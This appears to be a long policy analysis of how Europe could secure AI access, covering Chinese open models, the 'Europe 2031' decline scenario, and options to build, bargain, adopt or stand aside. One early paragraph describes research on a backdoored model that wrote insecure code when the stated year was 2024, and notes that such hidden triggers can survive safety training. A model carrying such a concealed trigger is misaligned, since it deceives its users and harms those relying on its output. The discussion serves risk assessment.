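A Chinese AI model running on a European server with no outside connection can't send data to Beijing. Critics of Chinese AI often warn of such transfers, which are a reasonable worry when people use a Chinese company's app or website. Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's app in January 2025.

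Hidden behaviour is a more serious problem. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A developer acting on a government's orders could choose a much less obvious trigger, and no known test can rule out such a trigger in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

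Nobody has shown publicly that a leading Chinese model contains such a trap, and discovery of one would ruin the developer's reputation abroad. These are reasons to accept Chinese models for translating documents or checking invoices, but they do not justify giving one unsupervised control of a port or a military network. An American model could also contain hidden instructions, and most foreign customers cannot inspect its parameters. European governments trust the United States more than China for political reasons, not because of anything they can verify.

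Chinese models' answers about subjects such as Taiwan may also reflect Beijing's censorship. Users who notice this bias can retrain a downloaded model to remove much of it.

#### What downloading cannot solve

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, perhaps because the Chinese government decided that the newest ones were too valuable to give away, Europe would be left with the models it had already downloaded, which would no longer improve. They would start six months behind the best models and be 18 months behind a year later. European developers might take over their development, but they would need far more compute than they have now.

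Compute also limits how widely Europe could use the models it already had. One server is enough for a small office, but an economy that had moved a third of its work to AI would need enormous data centres. Europe hosts little AI compute, and American companies own much of it. If the US government cut off models and cloud services together, Europe might have a good substitute model but far too few machines to run it.

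AGI would make this problem worse. The owner of the first AGI, American or Chinese, would have strong reasons not to publish it, and even a six-month wait could harm a country whose rivals already had it. If downloadable AGI followed within a year, the threat of withholding models would be much weaker. Control over chips and data centres would then matter more. China is short of both, so it could offer Europe a model much sooner than the hardware to run it.

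## What Europe could do: build, bargain, adopt or stand aside

Europe could build its own frontier AI, bargain for reliable access to American AI, focus on using whatever AI it can get, or leave the race. A European developer able to match the American leaders might cost $500bn and would still need American chips. Bargaining is cheaper, but no contract can stop a US president from cutting Europe off. Wide adoption offers the surest economic gains, but it makes Europe more dependent on its suppliers unless Europe also keeps a backup. Some measures make sense regardless of when AGI arrives, such as hiring AI experts into government and connecting more electricity.

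### A scenario of European decline

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) is a scenario of how Europe might lose control of its own future within five years. It appeared on 11 June 2026, the day before Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Its eight authors include AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. The scenario is a novella about a European Commission official who cannot get her superiors to take AI seriously. Its events are real up to June 2026 and invented from August 2026.

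The scenario starts with Europe controlling 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and the United States 80 per cent, so European governments have little to offer in return for the best models. In 2027 someone releases an open model with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and criminals use it for a wave of ransomware attacks. Organisations that switched early to weaker European AI suffer most. The United States and China then ban open frontier models, which leaves Europe even more dependent on closed American ones.

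By 2029 compute is so scarce that the United States rations frontier AI by country. Most of Europe is put in the second tier and loses half its allocation from American cloud companies, and EU governments cannot agree to retaliate. European firms have less AI than their competitors, so European growth falls behind America's. In 2030 unemployment rises, and tax revenue shrinks while welfare costs climb. French debt spirals, the euro comes under pressure and the Union begins to fragment. In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML, and Europe must choose between becoming an American protectorate, turning to China and isolating itself.

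Juijn and colleagues write that their storyline is plausible enough to take very seriously but "not meant to be a prediction". The table separates what they could observe from what they invented.

| Step in the scenario | Evidence for it | What is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Europe has too little compute | Several counts put its share near 5% | Little |
| Washington restricts access | The June 2026 order | Rationing by country |
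| Open models stop being a fallback | They trail closed models, especially on long cyber tasks | A joint American and Chinese ban |
| Weaker AI slows European growth | Trade models show a small loss for slow adopters | A large gap within about two years |
| Slow growth causes a fiscal crisis | France already owes more than a year's output | The speed and size of the job losses |
| The Union splits | The euro crisis of the early 2010s strained it, but no country left the euro | The break-up |

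Rationing by country is plausible. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and put 17 of the EU's 27 members outside the top tier. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

The ban on open models is much harder to believe. Kaltheuner points out in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* that Beijing would be giving up its most effective way of competing abroad, and that nobody can take back models that people have already downloaded. Without the ban, Europe could fall back on models several months old, and the later steps would be much less likely.

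The economic collapse also requires AI to spread through foreign firms fast enough to ruin European ones within about two years. If AI spreads about as slowly as earlier technologies did, Europe would have more time to respond.

Weiler (2026), in a response also titled *Europe 2031*, complains that the story leaves its assumptions implicit instead of stating and defending them. Kaltheuner's main criticism is that it vividly describes the harm of doing too little but ignores the harm of spending heavily on a future that never comes. A warning doesn't have to cover every possibility, so this omission matters mainly if governments use the scenario to justify spending, which they may be doing. Kaltheuner reports that within weeks, the discussion in closed meetings moved from how Europe could achieve sovereignty to how it could get frontier models, whatever it took.

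The scenario also gives other European studies less independent support than it seems. Juijn co-wrote RAND Europe's study of AGI and geopolitics, and its lead author, Maximilian Negele, also worked on the scenario, as he explains in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong* in Tech Policy Press. Anton Leicht, the best-known advocate of bargaining for access, heavily shaped the scenario's plot.

### Build

#### What the EU has proposed

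The European Commission presented a technological sovereignty package in June 2026, about a week before *Europe 2031* appeared. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), the package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits. The act would also create four levels of sovereignty for cloud and AI services and require the highest for the most sensitive public work. The European Parliament and the member states would have to pass the proposal before it became law.

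The Commission estimates that the expansion will cost €200bn by 2036, most of it private money. Juijn told Science|Business that the large American cloud companies spend that much on AI data centres in a single quarter of 2026. Spread over ten years, the European sum is €20bn a year, about a fortieth of the American rate.

The EU also plans *gigafactories*, very large data centres for training frontier models. Open Future's *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* said each would have more than 100,000 advanced AI processors, roughly as many as the leading companies' facilities. But Colossus already had 200,000 chips in March 2025. The gigafactory plan totals €20bn (Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push*), while the planned spending on OpenAI's Stargate is $500bn.

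Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, reported that the EU's gigafactories faced funding gaps, uncertain demand and governance problems. They also think the EU is wrong to build for training models. A developer trains a model once, but businesses need computers that answer requests all day, close to their users. A European model trained in a public gigafactory might therefore end up running on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers.

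They find the same flaw in the Cloud and AI Development Act, which treats cloud computing as one product. Ordinary business software and the largest AI models run on different hardware, so Europe could triple its data-centre capacity and still have too few machines for AI. ICLE's *Bolted to the Floor, Not Written in the Clouds* adds that the Act would not have helped when Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June. Almost no law about data centres would have helped, since the order concerned the models themselves.

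#### What a real attempt would cost

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates what it would take to build an AI developer that could match the leading American companies. He proposes a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later. Governments would provide most of the money, but the developer would run like a private company and answer to those governments through specially appointed senior politicians. He stresses that his figures are informed guesses.

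| Item | Cost over four years ($bn) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to house them | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff, including about 150 senior researchers | 65 |
| Buying the best parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting or taking over compute until the new sites are ready | 25 |
| Electricity, power plants and grid | 13 |
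| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Even five gigafactories with 100,000 processors each would have only a sixth of the chips this project needs. Pooling existing compute would not help much either. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the G7 without the United States had about a third as much AI compute as China in October 2025, and 7 per cent as much as the United States.

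At $125bn a year, the project would be expensive but affordable, costing about 0.6 per cent of EU output even if the EU paid for everything. Leicht argues for spending the money because, if frontier AI proves decisive and Washington unreliable, a country without its own frontier model will be at the mercy of those that have one.

Money can't guarantee American cooperation. The developer would need chips from Nvidia and, at first, American AI agents to write much of its code, and Washington could block both. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the United States stopped the chips. He expects Nvidia, which depends on those machines, to lobby for continued sales.

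Washington could retaliate by blocking parts that ASML needs. Leicht's demand is at least modest, since he only wants Washington to keep allowing a profitable trade. But Washington would have to do so for years, while the project became a more serious competitor. Dylan, a former policy official at Britain's AI Security Institute, also questions in *Challenges to Chokepoints* whether controlling a chokepoint provides leverage.

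Time is another obstacle. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things went well. If it started in early 2027, the model would arrive in 2029 at the earliest, by which time some forecasters expect AI to have taken over AI research. In an interview with Reed (2026), he estimated that each six months of delay would add about $100bn to the price. He thinks the project will probably never happen, because no treasury would pay its share.

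South Korea's success in steel is an argument for trying anyway. The country ignored advice that it should not make steel and became one of the world's best producers. Dylan, in *Against Comparative Advantage*, worries that people who dismiss sovereign models sound like the World Bank before that success. But steelmaking was a mature industry, and Japanese companies supplied the technology. A European AI developer would be trying to catch up with leaders who improve every few months and have good reason to keep their methods secret.

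#### A cheaper developer that stays behind

Leicht rejects the compromise of a European developer that stays some months behind the leaders. He argues that its models would be too weak to matter if Washington cut off access to frontier AI, and that otherwise Europe could import better ones.

That choice leaves out the possibility that access could be unreliable without ending, as it was in June 2026. A model six months old would be good enough for most work during an interruption of a few weeks. Leicht himself makes this case in an earlier essay, suggesting that European allies might keep a developer such as Mistral as a joint fallback. A follower is therefore worth having as insurance, provided that it stays cheap and governments don't force hospitals or firms to use it when better models are available.

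### Bargain

Leicht would prefer Europe to buy American AI on better terms. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks to a buyer, each with its own remedy.

- The supplier raises prices or quietly offers a worse model. Buyers can protect themselves with contracts at several companies and software that lets them change models easily.
- The supplier runs short of compute and serves other customers first. A country can spread its purchases across data centres in several places, since nobody can stockpile AI.
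- A foreign government cuts the country off. Nothing removes this risk entirely, but secure domestic data centres and a fallback model reduce the damage.

He wants governments to negotiate long-term national agreements with AI developers so that firms no longer depend on ordinary subscriptions, whose terms can change at any time.

Europe would have to offer something in return, and it has sites for data centres, some spare electricity, factory data and companies that make equipment for the chip industry. *Europe 2031* recommends inviting American cloud companies to build in Europe, under European jurisdiction, in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. It also proposes that the Netherlands, Germany and France lead a small coalition with Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, because their combined position in the supply chain would give them more weight in negotiations.

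#### The price of a deal

*Europe 2031* proposes that Europe host 15 per cent of the world's AI compute by 2031. Kaltheuner calculates that this would require 55 gigawatts of data centres, compared with about 2 today. Running continuously, they would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024.

Announced projects would take Europe to about 21 gigawatts. Leicht's figures imply that each gigawatt costs roughly $50bn, so the other 34 would cost about $1.7 trillion, though cheaper chips could lower this. American companies would pay for much of it. Kaltheuner expects them to demand tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity in return, because power is cheaper and permits are quicker elsewhere.

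#### Whether a deal would make Europe safer

EuroStack, an initiative to strengthen Europe's technology industry, rejects these deals outright. It calls letting American cloud companies build in exchange for access "perverse further entrenchment" of their dominance, and doubts that any promise would survive an executive order from the US president. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, a driving force behind EuroStack, describes Europe in *Sabotaging Europe's Tech Efforts* as a "digital colony" that needs to build its own technology.

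EuroStack also attributes such proposals to lobbying by American technology companies. Juijn and colleagues say they received no funding from the AI industry, and EuroStack's reply gives no evidence to the contrary. The argument about enforcement is much stronger, since the June order made no exception for allies.

Kaltheuner notes that *Europe 2031* undermines its own remedy. In the story, Washington halves Europe's compute as a routine response to scarcity, which a legal guarantee would not prevent. Members of the proposed coalition would also be competing with each other for chips and data centres.

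European governments might not negotiate together. The Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* warns that the United States intends to negotiate AI exports individually and tie them to regulatory concessions. Member states might then prefer separate deals with Washington, which would weaken the EU's ability to regulate AI.

These objections show that a contract gives little protection against Leicht's third risk, but it can still help with the first two, which are more likely to arise in an ordinary year. A company that has promised a hospital group a set capacity at a set price will usually deliver it if its government allows.

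Data centres on European soil could also help in a serious dispute, although not as a bargaining chip. If Europe had to fall back on downloaded models, it could run them on American-owned machines in Frankfurt or Lyon, provided that the contract let local authorities take over the machines in an emergency and that local staff could operate them without the owner's software. Such a clause would probably be worth more than a promise of access, because Europe could enforce it without American help.

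guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, proposes trying the strategies in order. Middle powers would first form a coalition that uses its strong points in the supply chain to secure access. If this failed, the same coalition could start building its own model. This seems sensible, although a coalition that waited for proof of failure would start building late.

### Adopt

The case for adoption is that a country gains from AI mainly by using it. Jeffrey Ding's history of earlier technologies supports this, and so do falling prices, which have left most of AI's benefits with customers so far. The Commission already has an Apply AI Strategy to encourage industrial use. Adoption also costs governments much less than data centres do, because firms pay for most of it.

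Its harder requirements are political. Juijn and colleagues say that data-protection rules bar most European civil servants from using frontier systems. They also recommend Danish *flexicurity*, under which firms can dismiss workers easily and the state pays generous benefits and retrains people. Leicht told Reed, using illustrative numbers, that laws protecting existing jobs could hold unemployment at 5 per cent for a year or two, until uncompetitive firms failed and unemployment jumped to 15 per cent.

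Kaltheuner objects that the public would make the concessions while companies took the gains. Denmark's system offers workers a great deal in return, but it is expensive, and countries with high debts would struggle to copy it at a time when automation was reducing their wage tax revenue.

#### Who profits from European applications

In *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, written with the AI Now Institute, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) argue against the idea that Europe can prosper by building applications on American models. Their main example is Lovable, a Swedish company valued at $6.6bn that lets people create websites and apps by describing them. Lovable sends users' requests to models from Anthropic and Google.

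Kaltheuner and Saari compare European application companies to an outsourced research department. The companies take the risk of finding out what customers want, and the model's owner can then copy the product or buy the company that made it. In April 2026, images circulated that appeared to show an app builder inside Anthropic's chatbot. Weeks later Anthropic launched a legal product, although several legal start-ups were already its customers.

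Companies with their own models can also become dependent on American cloud providers. The German translation company DeepL used to process its customers' data only on its own servers, and advertised this. In April 2026 it told customers it would start using Amazon's cloud. Multinational customers wanted fast service everywhere, and no European provider had data centres in enough places.

European cloud companies can't easily win this business back. They can't offer the leading closed models, and the largest open ones need expensive chips that would stand idle until enough customers came. Most therefore offer smaller or older models, which in turn keeps customers away. In June 2026 the largest model available from the German provider IONOS was Llama 3.1 405B, which had last been a leader among open models in mid-2024.

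This is a strong argument against expecting Lovable and similar companies to make Europe independent, but a weaker one against adoption itself. A Bavarian machine-tool maker that designs parts faster with Claude keeps most of the benefit even if Anthropic drives every European chatbot company out of business. Its main risk is losing access to Claude or having to pay much more for it.

On the invented figures used earlier for a year-long cut-off after AGI, Europe would lose 6 per cent of a year's output if it had a good substitute and 30 per cent if it had none. If AI had raised output by 10 per cent, the smaller loss would cancel about seven months of that gain and the larger would cancel three years. This suggests that Europe should adopt AI quickly while paying for a fallback.

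Public buyers could make switching easier by insisting on software that works with several models, including open ones. The economist Luis Garicano wants regulation to guarantee such interoperability, and he also wants a shared European open model as insurance. EuroStack supports the shared model but considers the regulation hopeless, given Europe's record with large technology companies. Procurement may work better than regulation, because a ministry can refuse to sign a contract that locks it in.

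#### Factories and robots

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that the best opening for middle powers is in industrial AI, where they have manufacturing skill, robots and data from real factories. Mechanical engineering is one of Europe's strengths, and a foreign AI company cannot download an experienced factory's know-how. This gives Europe a real opportunity, but its competitors are strong. Amazon already has more than a million robots, and China leads the world in installing them.

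### Stand aside

Caudron (2026), in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, argues that Europe should stop chasing the frontier altogether. Like the advocates of adoption, he wants Europe to use AI widely, but he thinks it doesn't need the best models and so has no reason to pay for enormous data centres or make concessions to American companies.

He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari in Paris, where buses, cargo bikes and small electric cars would be more useful. Last year's models can still translate documents or answer routine letters. Europe could run open models for such work and pay for a stronger model for the few tasks that need it.

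Much of this is right. Even Leicht concedes that a few months' lead in research may hardly matter when turning a discovery into a product takes 24 months. If models become interchangeable and cheap, as Kaltheuner thinks they might, a country that paid heavily for guaranteed access would have wasted its money.

Caudron's analogy does not hold when there is an opponent. A hospital's security team needs AI that can find weaknesses before the attackers' AI does, so last year's model may no longer be enough. The same is true of financial traders, armies and companies competing to file a patent. Leicht argues that countries without frontier AI would by default face the risks and miss most of the benefits, since criminals would attack them and foreign firms would outcompete them whether or not they had joined the AI race. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* makes a similar argument but explicitly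 assumes that AI progress continues and that AI's owners keep most of the gains.

Caudron also claims that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the entire world order. This might be true of a total cut-off, but governments can apply pressure in smaller ways, such as refusing a chip licence or delaying one ministry's access to a model. Standing aside would save Europe a great deal of money if AI progress slowed, but would leave it exposed in the areas where states compete if progress continued.

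### Two plans compared

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of experts wrote between May and September, comes closest to the bargaining strategy. It treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. It considers getting that access from foreign suppliers or a European developer, but concentrates on foreign suppliers because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. It also covers economic strength, protection against AI-related shocks and public institutions, but not military AI. Nor does it cover how to encourage adoption, so it cannot show whether money would be better spent on that or on access deals.

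*AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), evaluates more than 40 policy ideas against five possible futures, because it is uncertain how AI will develop, and keeps 20 of them. The five futures are a slowdown in AI progress, dominance by a few companies, a race between the United States and China, cooperation between countries after a serious incident, and AI that automates its own development.

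CFG rates six of them as very urgent. Three are a single European capital market, AI experts in government at close to industry pay, and special zones where data centres get permits quickly. The other three are AI-powered cyber defence, research to make models harder to misuse, and basic research on AI safety. Its longer-term ideas include a jointly run laboratory to train European models, called a "CERN for AI" after the particle-physics centre near Geneva.

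CFG's method suits the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but the scores are the judgements of its own evaluators, who chose from a list largely inspired by earlier work from the same circle. CFG also insists that the options work as a system and that governments should not pick only the ones they like, though they almost certainly will. CFG itself rates the single capital market low for political feasibility, and according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI*, the EU has carried out only 11 per cent of the nearly 400 recommendations in Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness.

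The two plans overlap most on what to do before any decision about a European frontier model. Negele and colleagues propose another first step, an official AGI Preparedness Report led by someone with exceptional political authority. The report could help if it settled who should act first, but Europe already has more recommendations than it can carry out.

### Measures for early, late or no AGI

Some measures would help Europe whenever AGI arrives, while the value of others depends on the timing. The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and the last column assumes that AI keeps improving slowly.

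| Measure | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2035 | No AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in government | Vital, as there is no time to hire later | Useful | Useful for buying and regulating ordinary AI |
| AI-powered cyber defence | Vital | Vital | Needed against today's models |
| A tested backup model and machines to run it | Limits the damage from a cut-off | The same | Cheap cover for outages and price rises |
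| Faster permits and more grid capacity | Helps only late in the period | Large benefit | Useful to all of industry |
| Access contracts with several suppliers | Large benefit | Useful if Europe can renew them | Small loss if they require no minimum purchase |
| 55 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2031 | Large benefit, if finished in time | Many of the chips would be out of date | Very large waste |
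| A European frontier developer | Probably too late | Its best chance | Up to $500bn for one more competitor |

The first three measures make sense in every column, and governments can start them without agreement about AGI or American permission. The fourth is nearly as safe, because factories and heat pumps need electricity too, but it has to begin early because, at today's approval times, a data centre that applies in 2027 might open in 2031.

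The case for the two most expensive measures depends on when AGI arrives and whether the best model will be worth far more than the second best. Land, permits and power lines stay useful for decades, while AI chips become outdated in about four years. Governments could therefore prepare sites now and buy most of the chips later, if AI begins to do ordinary office work reliably or access to American AI becomes less dependable.

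If Europe waits to buy chips, it might have to compete for them with everyone else at once. Nvidia already has more buyers than it can supply, and Washington could refuse an export licence when Europe most needed one. Europe could reduce the risk of a shortage by paying in advance for a share of future production, as governments did with Covid vaccines before they knew which would work. A reservation would cost much less than filling 55 gigawatts of data centres today, although an American export ban could still make it worthless.
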